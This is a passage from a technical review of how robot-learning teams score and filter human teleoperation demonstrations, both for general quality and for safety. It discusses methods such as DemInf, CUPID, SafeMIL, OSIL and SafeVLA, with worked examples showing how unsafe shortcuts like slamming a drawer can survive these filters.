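Within each task Xu and colleagues studied, the mean squared position varied by only about 4%, so the spectral score depended almost entirely on length. They show example episodes of 160 and 360 samples from a task that involves fitting a square nut onto a peg. If the two had equal mean squared positions, the longer one would score about five times worse, (360/160)², however smoothly the operator moved. Ranking 300 demonstrations of this task by spectral score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by length, with a rank correlation of 0.999. Keeping the better half by either method selected the same 150 demonstrations.

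Gently closing the drawer from earlier takes six times as long as slamming it along the same path. If each episode contains only the closing, the gentle one scores 36 times worse. Suppose a team has 60 gentle closings and 40 slams and keeps the best-scoring half. It keeps all 40 slams and only ten gentle closings, so a policy that copies the frequencies in its data slams the drawer 80% of the time instead of 40%.

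### Other scores that mostly measure length

Spectral arc length has a similar problem. Bassi tested it on robomimic demonstrations from operators whom the dataset's creators had graded as better, okay or worse. The test measured how often a score ranks a random demonstration by a better operator above one by a worse operator, where guessing would get 50%. Spectral arc length ranked 95.2% of these pairs correctly, but ranking by the number of steps alone got 95.7%. The worse operators took 304 steps on average, and the better ones took 143.

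When Bassi compared only demonstrations of similar length, the accuracy of spectral arc length fell to 62.8%, while mean jerk's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 89.6%. These figures are rough because the most closely matched group included only seven demonstrations by worse operators. But the gap between the two scores changed consistently in one direction as Bassi narrowed the range of lengths, and the same pattern appeared on a second task.

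Shorter demonstrations indicated greater skill in this data because weaker operators fumbled and took longer. But where the unsafe method is quicker, a short demonstration would not be a reliable sign of safety.

Trajectory-envelope distance has a different flaw. Bassi applied it to 3,900 machine-generated episodes, all exactly 150 steps long, of which 18.4% succeeded. It ranked a success above a failure only 37.6% of the time. Many failed episodes hovered near the object, and a smooth curve follows that motion more closely than the larger movements needed to grasp and carry the object. Selecting the episodes with the best scores therefore kept more failures, and policies trained on them succeeded 24.0% of the time, against 36.0% for policies trained on equally large random selections.

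### Mutual information

DemInf, from Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, rewards predictable actions. It estimates the mutual information between the situation $S$ and the action $A$:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

$H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are across the dataset, and $H(A\mid S)$ measures how uncertain the action still is once the situation is known. Their difference is large when operators do many different things over a task but act alike in the same situation. Such data should be easier to clone.

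To score single demonstrations, DemInf compresses each situation and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers. For each recorded moment, it finds, for example, the five other moments most similar in both situation and action, and notes the distance to the fifth. It then counts all the moments whose situations lie within that distance. The moment scores well if there are only about five, because people in that situation mostly acted alike, and worse if there are fifty, because most people did something else. DemInf makes the same count for actions, which lowers the score of actions that are common everywhere, and averages the results over the demonstration.

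This calculation doesn't favor gentle actions over rough ones. When 60 operators close a drawer gently and 40 slam it from the same position, the uncertainty about the action is 0.67, which is also the lowest possible cloning loss in the earlier example. Deleting either all the slams or all the gentle closings reduces the uncertainty to zero. Since common actions tend to have closer neighbors, the score probably favors whichever habit most operators share.

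Hejna and colleagues assume that every demonstration succeeds, and warn that the score can favor long pauses because standing still is predictable. They also found that the score was highest while the arm moved freely and lowest around the grasp. Damage often happens on contact, so an average over the whole episode may depend mostly on moments when nothing could break.

### Success in test rollouts

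Other scores use the robot's own results. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Demo-SCORE. This method trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it at several stages of training, and labels each rollout as a success or a failure. A small classifier then learns to estimate a rollout's chance of success from the robot's joint readings at a single moment. Demo-SCORE applies this classifier to every moment of each human demonstration and discards demonstrations whose average estimate falls below a threshold.

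A classifier trained only on task-success labels can filter out methods that work for people but not for the robot. In a task that involved picking up a marker, it tended to discard demonstrations in which the operator held the marker by the edge of its cap. If the objects were glasses, removing unreliable grips would also prevent breakages. But an unsafe shortcut can be very reliable, so the classifier may keep it. The main version of the classifier also receives no camera images, so it has no direct information about whether a laptop is on the table.

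### Influence on the policy

Influence scores estimate how a policy would change if a demonstration had more or less weight in training. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this without retraining the policy for each demonstration. For a demonstration $\xi$ and $m$ test rollouts $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$ of equal length $H$, their score is

$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_j)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_j}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

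The term $\psi$ estimates how much extra weight on the recorded pair $(s,a)$ would raise the log-probability of the policy's action $a'$ in situation $s'$. The return $R$ is 1 if the rollout succeeded and −1 if it failed. A demonstration therefore scores well if it makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely.

Suppose that slamming always closes the drawer, while a gentle push stops short one time in ten. A policy that slams 40% of the time closes the drawer in 94% of attempts and closes it safely in 54%. Slamming more often would raise the completion rate, so an accurate influence score is higher for slams than for gentle closings. Deleting every gentle closing from the demonstrations would raise completion to 100% and lower safe completion to zero. If both methods always worked, changing how often the policy slams wouldn't affect completion,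 so any difference in score between slams and gentle closings would be noise.

The result depends on what counts as success. In one of Agia and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations included both methods equally often, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. In tests with that background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. The policy succeeded only 44% of the time, which the researchers attribute to these errors, so a falling book evidently counted as a failure.

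Filtering with CUPID raised success to 84%. DemInf gave higher scores to the steadier horizontal pulls and barely improved success. If a falling book had counted as success, there would have been no reason for CUPID to remove the demonstrations that caused it.

The same formula could therefore work as a safety filter if $R$ were −1 for every rollout that exceeded a harm limit. Agia and colleagues used only 25 rollouts for each real-robot task, so a person could label them quickly. But those rollouts would have to come from a policy trained on unfiltered data, and Sojib and colleagues point out that running such a policy on a real robot can be risky.

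*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing demonstrations with a small reference set of desirable ones. Its method, QoQ, computes how training on each recorded moment would change the policy and compares that change with the one each reference moment would produce. It keeps the closest match for each recorded moment and averages these match scores over the episode. On a simulated can-moving task with ten successful reference demonstrations, 99.4% of the data QoQ kept came from successful episodes, compared with 55.4% of the full dataset.

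The reference set determines which demonstrations QoQ scores highly. Lee and colleagues picked theirs at random from successful demonstrations, so a reference set for closing drawers might include some where the drawer was slammed. Using only gentle closings might raise the scores of gentle demonstrations, but they didn't test this.

Influence scores are becoming practical for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the computing time for one set of scores from 8,055 hours on a graphics processor to 26. On six real-robot tasks, a model trained on the best-scoring two thirds of the data succeeded in 68.0% of trials, compared with 60.0% for a model trained on all of it. With 150 trials for each model, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven if the models were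 equally good. Like CUPID, ATHENA bases its return only on whether the robot succeeds or fails.

### How two shortcuts would probably score

The table applies these formulas to two shortcuts: slamming a drawer, and carrying a jug over a laptop instead of around it. The entries are predictions for the case where both tasks succeed and nothing breaks or spills.

| Score | Slamming the drawer | Carrying the jug over the laptop |
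|---|---|---|
| Spectral score | Favored, because it is quick | Favored, because the direct route is quicker |
| Spectral arc length | Probably favored, because it is quick | Probably favored |
| Mean jerk | Penalized, unless tremor hides the difference | Little effect |
| Mutual information (DemInf) | Favored if most operators do it | Favored if most operators do it |
| Rollout success (Demo-SCORE) | Favored if it works more reliably for the robot | Favored if it works more reliably for the robot |
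| Influence on success (CUPID, ATHENA) | Favored if it raises the completion rate | Favored if it raises the completion rate |
| Similarity to a reference set (QoQ) | Depends on the reference set | Depends on the reference set |

### Bedi's audit of wrong actions

Bedi's June 2026 audit shows how some of these scores handle a tidy demonstration with one bad decision in it, though it did not test safety. Bedi spoiled 40% of the demonstrations, either mostly by adding wobble or by making the gripper open too early and drop the object. Bedi then used each of seven scores to select data for a new policy, always choosing 150 demonstrations to keep the amount of data the same.

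Against wobble, filtering worked well. A score that looks for statistical outliers in the actions raised success from 55.3% to 71.3%, almost matching the 72.0% from clean data alone, and a smoothness score reached 70.0%. These results varied widely between training runs. The same scores did not help when the operator dropped the object:

| How Bedi chose the data | Success when 40% of demonstrations drop the object |
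|---|---|
| Perfect filtering, using the hidden labels | 62.7% |
| Similarity to the nearest other demonstrations | 48.0% |
| Length | 38.7% |
| Agreement with the average path | 37.3% |
| No filtering | 36.0% |
| Outliers in the actions | 35.3% |
| Combination of action-based measures | 32.0% |
| Variation in the actions | 30.7% |
| Smoothness | 27.3% |

The nearest-neighbor score was the only clear improvement. Bedi says it recovered a third of the gap to perfect filtering, though the published figures give 45%. The score accounts for where the arm went as well as how it moved. The smoothness score ranked the defective demonstration above the clean one in about three quarters of pairs, because opening a gripper early doesn't make the arm shake.

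The simulator was simple, and with only three training runs per result, the apparent harm from smoothness filtering could be due to chance. Bedi also chose the two kinds of defect so that one would show in the actions and the other only in the arm's path, so the scores' failure to detect defects is partly a result of the experiment's design.

For unsafe shortcuts, the most important limit is that dropping the object makes the task fail, so a basic outcome check would have removed every one of those demonstrations. Unsafe shortcuts pass that check, so a team can't rely on it to catch the ones the quality score misses.

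### Finding defects and improving the policy

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), a follow-up in a more realistic simulator, found that differences in recording length can make quality scores look more accurate than they are. The task was to carry a bowl to a plate, and the robot dropped it on the way in 64 of 80 demonstrations. Successful episodes ended after about 325 steps, while the others ran to the limit of 500. Five scores separated the two groups perfectly on the full recordings, but their accuracy fell to between 44% and 76% when Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps.

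In that dataset, preferring short episodes helped because the defective episodes were long. Unsafe shortcuts tend to be short, so the same preference would keep them.

Better detection also didn't reliably produce a better policy. A score based on when the gripper opened was the most accurate, at 80.4%, but the resulting policy succeeded only 13.3% of the time. A score based on agreement with the average path of clean demonstrations was 63.8% accurate, and its policy succeeded 90.0% of the time. Without filtering, the policy succeeded 3.3% of the time.

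The 90.0% result warrants caution for two reasons. First, each filter kept 60 demonstrations, but only 16 clean ones existed, so even the best possible selection was 73% defective, compared with 80% before filtering. Such a large improvement from such a small change suggests that the policy was very sensitive to which demonstrations remained. Second, the path-based score needed a set of demonstrations already known to be clean, which a team without labels wouldn't have.

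Since a defect may last only a moment, it seems sensible to score each phase of a task separately. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, tried this on three tasks, using whichever score worked best for each of four phases and averaging the resulting ranks. The success rates were:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole episode | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
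| The same score in every phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| A different score for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |

Using a different score for each phase was never the best method. Bedi attributes this to averaging, which diluted the evidence because the drop happened in only one phase. For example, a defective demonstration might rank at 0 out of 1 in the lifting phase and 0.7 in the other three, for an average of 0.53. A clean one that ranked at 1 for lifting and 0.3 in the other phases would average 0.48 and rank below it. Results varied greatly between training runs, especially on the second task, where policies trained with the single whole-episode score had success rates from 0% to 100%.

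A slam could have little effect on an average taken over the whole episode, because it lasts less than a second. A safety filter could avoid this by using the episode's highest contact force instead.

### CuraEval and the value of using all the data

CuraEval (Xu et al., October 2026) tested whether these scores improve policies trained on ordinary human data. It used robomimic demonstrations that were all successful and came from operators with different levels of skill. For each score, it compared the selected demonstrations with a random selection of the same size and with the full set of 300.

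On the square-nut task, a policy trained on the shortest half of the demonstrations succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a random half. Selecting by jerk gave 77.6%. But training on all the data gave 79.7%, and no filtered set did significantly better in any of the three main comparisons. The highest average, 82.4%, came from keeping three quarters of the data by a spectral score that uses velocity instead of position. The true difference from using all the data could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 6.4.

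Some selections of demonstrations led to worse results than random selection. Xu and colleagues adapted a score that rewards varied paths and used it to keep a quarter of the data. Success on the square-nut task was 41.7%, compared with about 60–63% for three random selections of the same size. Of the 75 demonstrations the score kept, 51 came from the least skilled operators and two from the most skilled. Choosing the 75 shortest demonstrations instead kept three from the least skilled operators and 60 from the most skilled.

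The apparent benefit of filtering also depended on how Xu and colleagues tested the policies. At first, they saved several versions of each policy during training, tested each version 50 times and reported the best result. They later tested only the final version, 200 times, with the same evaluation seed for every policy. The table compares policies from the same three training runs on the square-nut task.

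| Training data | Best version, 50 tests each | Final version, 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Shortest three quarters | 86.7% | 79.5% |

A ten-point gain became a one-point loss when several parts of the test changed together. The experiment can't isolate the cause, but reporting the best of many noisy results is an obvious risk. If a policy's true success rate is 80% at each of 20 stages of training, and researchers test each stage 50 times, the best result will typically be about 90%. Safety measurements would have the same problem if a developer tested many versions and reported the one that did the least damage.

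### When quality scores are useful

Despite these problems, quality scores need no safety labels, and some are very fast to compute. Sojib and colleagues report that their score takes about ten seconds to rank a dataset, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID.

General quality scores seem to help most when the demonstrations are poor. Sojib and colleagues asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on each person's demonstrations. Removing the 40% that scored worst raised average success from 15% to 38%, and all five people's models improved. On demonstrations that other novices gave in simulation, keeping only the better half raised success on the square-nut task from 44% to 79%. CuraEval's robomimic data came from a more capable group, which may be why filtering helped so little there.

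DemInf can also find some mistakes that matter for safety. On a real dish-rack task, half the demonstrations contained a deliberate fault, such as dropping an object, moving jerkily or taking a long detour. DemInf separated these from the good demonstrations as well as human labels did, although the faulty ones were also much longer. Demo-SCORE raised success rates by an average of almost 30 percentage points across four real-robot tasks. A robot that fails less often will probably break fewer things, unless it succeeds more often by handling objects more roughly.

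A team could combine a quality score with a safety filter, but the order affects how many demonstrations remain. In the drawer example, keeping the shortest half first leaves 40 slams and ten gentle closings, and the safety filter then leaves only the ten gentle ones. Removing the slams first leaves 60 gentle closings, and the shortest half of those is 30. If the recordings include contact forces, the team could also compare peak force between the episodes the quality score keeps and those it deletes. A higher peak force in the kept episodes would suggest that the score favors rough demonstrations.

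## Learning a filter from bad examples and human preferences

Hardly anyone can assign a safety cost to every moment of a recording. A reviewer who sees an operator slam a drawer in a 20-second demonstration can easily say that the robot shouldn't copy the episode, but not how much of the harm belongs to each of its 1,000 rows. Several methods start from such judgments of whole episodes and infer the cost of each moment.

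The judgments can be quick to collect when bad episodes are common. The Siemens expert needed 15 seconds per episode. At that rate, finding 50 bad episodes takes about half an hour if 40% of the recordings are bad, but 21 hours if only 1% are.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Most of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a score, and the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. If $C(A)$ and $C(B)$ are the learned costs of two episodes, the probability that a person calls $A$ the worse one is

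$$P(A\text{ worse than }B)=\frac{e^{C(A)}}{e^{C(A)}+e^{C(B)}}$$

If a slam has a cost of 4 and a gentle closing has a cost of 1, the model predicts that reviewers will call the slam worse 95% of the time. With equal costs, it predicts an even split. Training adjusts the costs to make the reviewers' answers as likely as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer given. In the first example, the loss is 0.05 if the reviewer calls the slam worse and 3.05 if the reviewer calls the gentle closing worse.

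Adding 10 to both costs would leave every probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one episode is worse than another, but not whether either is safe enough, so someone still has to choose the limit.

### From rankings to filters

T-REX, a method from 2019, learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) explains that a network assigns a reward to each situation, and a Bradley-Terry loss trains it to give better demonstrations a higher total reward than worse ones. A policy then learns by trial and error to earn that reward. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, the policy often did better than the best demonstration.

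Brown and colleagues call ranking by people tedious and error-prone, and their method, D-REX, needs no human rankings. They clone a policy from the demonstrations, add more and more random noise to its actions, and assume that noisier behavior is worse. This is a sensible way to learn what skill looks like, but it would probably fail on unsafe shortcuts, because if the demonstrator slams the drawer, the slam with the least noise ranks highest.

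Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues used preferences more directly for filtering in *Learning to Discern* (2023). They learned a quality score from a small batch of labeled demonstrations and used it to rate demonstrations from other operators. Their labels described quality rather than harm, so the concerns about general quality scores also apply to this method.

### How SafeMIL works

SafeMIL, the 2025 method from Burnwal and colleagues, needs no ranking. It starts with a few episodes that someone has labeled as bad (50 in the experiments) and a larger unlabeled set (200) that mixes good and bad. SafeMIL compares groups of episodes because an unlabeled episode may be just as harmful as a labeled one, so one-to-one comparisons would often train the filter incorrectly.

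It draws $K$ episodes at random from the bad set and $K$ from the unlabeled set. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabeled episodes is good, the chance that the unlabeled group contains at least one good episode is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K$$

If 20% of the examples are good, the chance that a group contains at least one good example is 0.83 for a group of 8 and 0.97 for a group of 16. Burnwal and colleagues used groups of 128, which makes it almost certain.

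A small network then gives every moment a cost $\hat c$ between zero and one. The discounted sum of these costs over an episode $\tau$ is its estimated total cost, $\hat C(\tau)$. A group's score is the average over its $K$ episodes:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\hat C(\tau_1)+\dots+\hat C(\tau_K)}{K}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss trains the network to score the bad group higher than the unlabeled group. Over many random groups, the network learns which moments distinguish bad groups from unlabeled ones, without labels for individual moments.

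Finally, SafeMIL clones a policy from the unlabeled episodes, with less weight on the costly ones:

$$w(\tau)=e^{-\hat C(\tau)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, an episode with a cost of 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and one with a cost of 4 gets 0.02, so the safer episode counts 20 times as much. With $\beta=0.5$, the paper's setting, it counts 400 times as much. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each moment by $1-\hat c$, and the policy was about as safe on the two tasks they tested.

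The discount $\gamma$ is one of two SafeMIL settings that a team would need to check before using the method on household recordings. It is set to 0.99, so the weight given to later moments shrinks quickly over 1,000 moments. A slam 19 seconds into an episode would count less than one ten-thousandth as much as a slam at the start.

To save computing time, SafeMIL also learns the cost from random snippets of five or ten moments instead of whole episodes. At 50 moments per second, a 0.7-second slam fills 35 of an episode's 1,000 moments, so only about 4% of five-moment snippets from a bad episode include any of it. A group of 128 snippets would include about five that overlap a slam if drawn from the bad set, and about two if drawn from data in which 40% of episodes contain a slam. Training can pick up this difference, but it is small and noisy.

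### What the bad examples leave out

The theory behind SafeMIL assumes that all bad episodes have similar costs. If every bad episode costs 10 and a good one costs nothing, a group of eight bad episodes averages 10 and an unlabeled group of eight with one good episode averages 8.75, so the bad group correctly ranks as more costly. But if the labeled bad episodes are milder and cost only 7, the unlabeled group has the higher true cost. Larger groups make this wrong order more certain. If 20% of the unlabeled episodes are good, the unlabeled average approaches 8 as the group grows, which is still above 7.

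Burnwal and colleagues designed their test data to meet the assumption, taking the bad episodes from the top quarter of costs and the good ones from the bottom quarter, and leaving out the rest. On one walking task, the good episodes had an average cost of 12 and the bad ones 325. Household recordings would include many episodes in the middle, such as someone pushing a drawer a little too hard.

The network also never receives the true costs, which is an even greater difficulty. With large groups, the loss raises the cost of whatever is more common in the bad set than in the unlabeled set, and lowers the cost of everything else. Suppose a team has 200 unlabeled recordings of people tidying a desk and 50 others that a reviewer labeled as bad, all for slamming the drawer. The learned costs in this table are invented but follow that pattern.

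| What the operator did | Share of bad set | Share of unlabeled set | Learned cost | Share after weighting ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked carefully | 0% | 20% | 1 | 47% |
| Slammed the drawer | 100% | 60% | 4 | 7% |
| Carried a jug over the laptop | 0% | 20% | 1 | 47% |

The filter nearly eliminates slamming, but it more than doubles the share of episodes in which the jug passes over the laptop, because nobody labeled any of those episodes as bad. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), a follow-up to SafeMIL, also warns that a robot may not learn to avoid behavior missing from the bad examples.

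They also tested what happens when the bad set is small or contains the wrong kind of episode. On a task of driving in circles, policies became gradually less safe as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to five. When the bad episodes both did harm and performed the task poorly, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of two tasks. A robot can fail in many ways, and a few examples can't cover them all. A reviewer should therefore label episodes that finish the task but do harm, and use an outcome check to catch failures.

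### Degrees of harm

In 2023, Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, treated unlabeled data as a mixture of exactly two kinds of behavior, safe and unsafe. Let $d(s,a)$ be how often an action occurs in a situation, and let $u$ be the unsafe share of the data. Then

$$d_{\text{all}}=(1-u)\,d_{\text{safe}}+u\,d_{\text{bad}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_{\text{all}}-u\,d_{\text{bad}}}{1-u}$$

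The labeled episodes give $d_{\text{bad}}$, so the method can subtract the unsafe part and clone what is left. It estimates $u$ as the smallest ratio of $d_{\text{all}}$ to $d_{\text{bad}}$ in the data, which is the most it can subtract without making any frequency negative. If 40 of 100 unlabeled closings are slams and the bad set contains only slams, the ratio is 0.4 and the subtraction removes every slam.

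This works less well when harm comes in degrees. Suppose 10% of unlabeled closings are violent slams, 30% are firm pushes that sometimes chip a glass, and 60% are gentle. The bad set is half slams and half firm pushes. The ratios are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for slams and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for firm pushes, so the method subtracts with the smaller one, $u=0.2$. This removes the slams, but firm pushes still make up 25% of what the policy copies, even though they were half of the bad examples.

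OSIL allows the unlabeled data to contain any degree of harm. Like SafeMIL, it learns a cost for each moment with a Bradley-Terry loss, but it compares short stretches in pairs rather than in groups. It then trains a second network, $Q$, to estimate the total cost that will follow an action. If carrying a jug over a laptop often ends in a spill, $Q$ can be high when the operator chooses that path, seconds before any water falls, while a filter that looks only eight steps ahead would miss the risk at that point.

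OSIL's stated goal is to copy the demonstrations as closely as possible while keeping expected cost below a limit. In practice it minimizes

$$L(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

The left term is the cloning loss, and the right term penalizes the cost that would follow the policy's own action in a starting situation $s_0$. The weight $\lambda$ adapts during training. If the cost of the policy's actions would be 1 higher than that of the operators' actions, $\lambda$ rises to 2.7 times its base value, and if it would be 1 lower, $\lambda$ falls to 0.37 times. The formula doesn't include the limit, so OSIL discourages harm but doesn't guarantee that the policy stays below it.

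### Results in simulation

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks. In three of them, a walking, swimming or four-legged robot must move fast without breaking a speed limit. In the others, a small robot drives in circles, reaches goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. They compared SafeMIL with cloning all the unlabeled data, two ways of weighting it (DWBC, which uses a classifier, and a T-REX-style preference score) and SafeDICE. In the table, zero marks the cost level of a reference policy that learned from the true costs and rewards. Lower numbers are safer.

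| Task | Clone everything | Best other method | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 (SafeDICE) | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 (T-REX-style) | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 (T-REX-style) | 0.9 |
| Circles | 83.4 | 4.8 (T-REX-style) | 39.2 |
| Goals | 10.3 | 11.0 (T-REX-style) | 5.6 |
| Buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 (DWBC) | −10.3 |

The paper's headline figure, that SafeMIL performs 3.7 times better than the best alternative, is the median of six ratios ranging from 0.12 on the circles task to 29.9 for the ant. SafeMIL was much safer on the three speed-limit tasks. On circles, however, it was eight times as far above the reference as the T-REX-style score, and on buttons it was no safer than cloning everything.

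Measuring cost relative to a reference policy also makes the ratios look larger. If the reference had a cost of 20 on the walker task, the full costs would be 26.9 for SafeDICE and 21.2 for SafeMIL, a reduction of about a fifth rather than almost sixfold. On most tasks, rewards stayed close to those from cloning all the demonstrations.

OSIL's reported advantage over the best alternative is nearly 2.8 times, averaged over the same six tasks. Its unlabeled data was more realistic because it included every episode with a reasonable reward, whatever the cost. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most of these tasks, although it was safer than its competitors in Jang and colleagues' own tests, where one program generated the safe episodes and another the unsafe ones. The 2.8 and 3.7 figures can't be compared, because the two papers scale cost differently and OSIL's experiments did not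 include SafeMIL.

Burnwal and colleagues found that OSIL's cost model recovered the true total cost of episodes on three tasks and partly recovered it on the other three. This is encouraging because the method receives only a few bad examples.

In all of these experiments, trained programs rather than people produced the demonstrations, and the harm was breaking a speed limit or entering a hazard. None involved a gripper or anything breakable. A robot's speed and position are in its data, but a soaked laptop may be visible only in the camera images, and the force on a wineglass may not be recorded at all.

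### Labeling safe examples instead

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) used human demonstrations on a real robot, though for driving rather than handling objects. One operator steered a wheeled robot around obstacles with a joystick and recorded ten careful runs, ten fast and possibly unsafe runs, and 94 unlabeled runs.

Their method learns from the careful runs which actions are acceptable in which situations, then copies the fast runs as closely as it can within those limits. A classifier scores how typical each pair of situation and action is of the careful runs, and the method accepts any pair that scores above the lowest 1% of the careful data. Each trained policy had ten attempts to reach the goal.

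| How the policy learned | Reached the goal | Seconds to goal | Time too close to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the careful runs only | 8 of 10 | 36.0 | 3.8% |
| Cloning all the data the classifier accepts | 6 of 10 | 15.8 | 6.4% |
| Matching both kinds of run (DemoDICE) | 8 of 10 | 15.9 | 0.7% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 | 0% |

The policy that copied only careful runs was slow and still drove too close to obstacles, perhaps because ten runs gave it no examples to follow once it drifted. DexDICE was more than twice as fast and had no violations. But there were only ten attempts, and a policy that succeeds 80% of the time would complete all ten about one time in nine.

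SafeMIL can miss a kind of harm that nobody labeled as bad, whereas DexDICE, which learns from safe examples, would reject it because no careful operator did it. But DexDICE may also reject harmless behavior that is missing from the careful runs, such as a way of recovering from a bump. That is probably the better error for a robot near glasses and laptops. Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their policy would never enter the unsafe region, but they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover the policy they trained.

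### Robot arms and vision-language-action models

Preferences can also train a policy directly, without a separate filter. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, did this with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls robot arms. The model attempts each task many times, and software ranks the attempts and pairs the best with the worst. For a better attempt $\tau_w$ and a worse one $\tau_l$, the loss is

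$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right]\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again. An attempt's score is how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ was. The constant $\eta$ scales the difference between two attempts' scores, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

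When the ranking of attempts emphasized safety, collisions fell by 37%. The ranking was computed without human comparisons, from a cost function that a language model wrote for each stage of the task, a bonus for success, and the probability the policy itself assigned to the attempt. Including that probability could rank unsafe shortcuts higher, because a policy trained on people who slam drawers gives slamming a high probability. The cost function would have to penalize shortcuts heavily enough to outweigh this effect.

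*SafeVLA*, probably the best-known safety training for these models, relies on rules instead of preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for five kinds of danger in simulated homes, such as knocking over nearby fragile objects or touching a hot stove. Each violation counts as one point against the robot. The robot then learns by trial and error to complete tasks, with a penalty that adjusts during training to keep these points within a limit. The team compared this method with FLaRe, an earlier training method without safety rules.

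| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82% | 87% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91% | 93% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 61% | 64% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total cost fell by 84% with no loss of success, but the robot still averaged about eight points of cost per attempt at the hardest task. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes this kind of training for treating safety as a penalty, which leaves nothing to stop a dangerous action when the robot is running.

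Writing rules for every home would take a lot of work. *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces hand-made cost labels with scores from a vision-language model that follows a written rubric. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, it reports 57% lower safety costs on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's.

Safety training can also make a robot worse at harmless tasks. A model trained on *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a dataset for preventing injuries to people, learned to do nothing when an action would be dangerous, but its average score on one set of ordinary manipulation tests fell from 73.7% to 63.5%.

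No published study appears to have used people's safety judgments to filter teleoperated household demonstrations and then measured the damage the trained robot did. Cost may be one reason. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that feedback from physical test runs is expensive to collect and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences. Filtering existing recordings avoids unsafe exploration because the raters only watch the recordings.

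### When the labels are wrong

Some labeling errors do little harm. Burnwal and colleagues replaced 20% of OSIL's bad examples on the circles task with random unlabeled episodes, and it still did better than the other methods. Its performance fell as they raised the share to 50%. The arithmetic explains why random errors are fairly mild. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the bad set consists of random unlabeled episodes, the difference between the two sets becomes

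$$(1-\varepsilon)\,d_{\text{bad}}+\varepsilon\,d_{\text{all}}-d_{\text{all}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,(d_{\text{bad}}-d_{\text{all}})$$

With 20% errors, the signal is 20% weaker but still points the right way.

Errors that raters share are more serious. Video doesn't show force, so raters may never label an episode as bad when the demonstrator forces a drawer. The filter then makes these episodes more common, as with the jug over the laptop in the earlier example. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because they watch the same video.

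Automatic raters can have the same limitation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* prompts a model to choose the less safe of two moments, given two camera views of each. The prompt sensibly ranks a toppled object as worse than a touched one, but the model can't distinguish a light touch from a crushing grip using still images alone. Showing raters force readings next to the video would help where the robot has a suitable sensor. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) says that camera-based touch sensors can capture the shape of a contact and information about its force.

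Raters can also miss harm by looking only at the result. *SafeStage* (2026) calls a completed but dangerous task an "unsafe success." One example is an object that seems properly placed but becomes unstable after the scene settles. A rater who skips to the last frame, or whose video ends too soon, would approve it.

Some raters may favor speed because a quick, confident slam can look more skillful than a slow push, especially if raters are asked which demonstration is "better." Asking which one is more likely to damage something should reduce this bias.

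In the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting difference in cost between the slam and the gentle closing is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who call the slam worse. The table shows the results of applying this formula to the earlier dataset of 40 slams and 60 gentle closings, with SafeMIL's weights and $\beta=1$.

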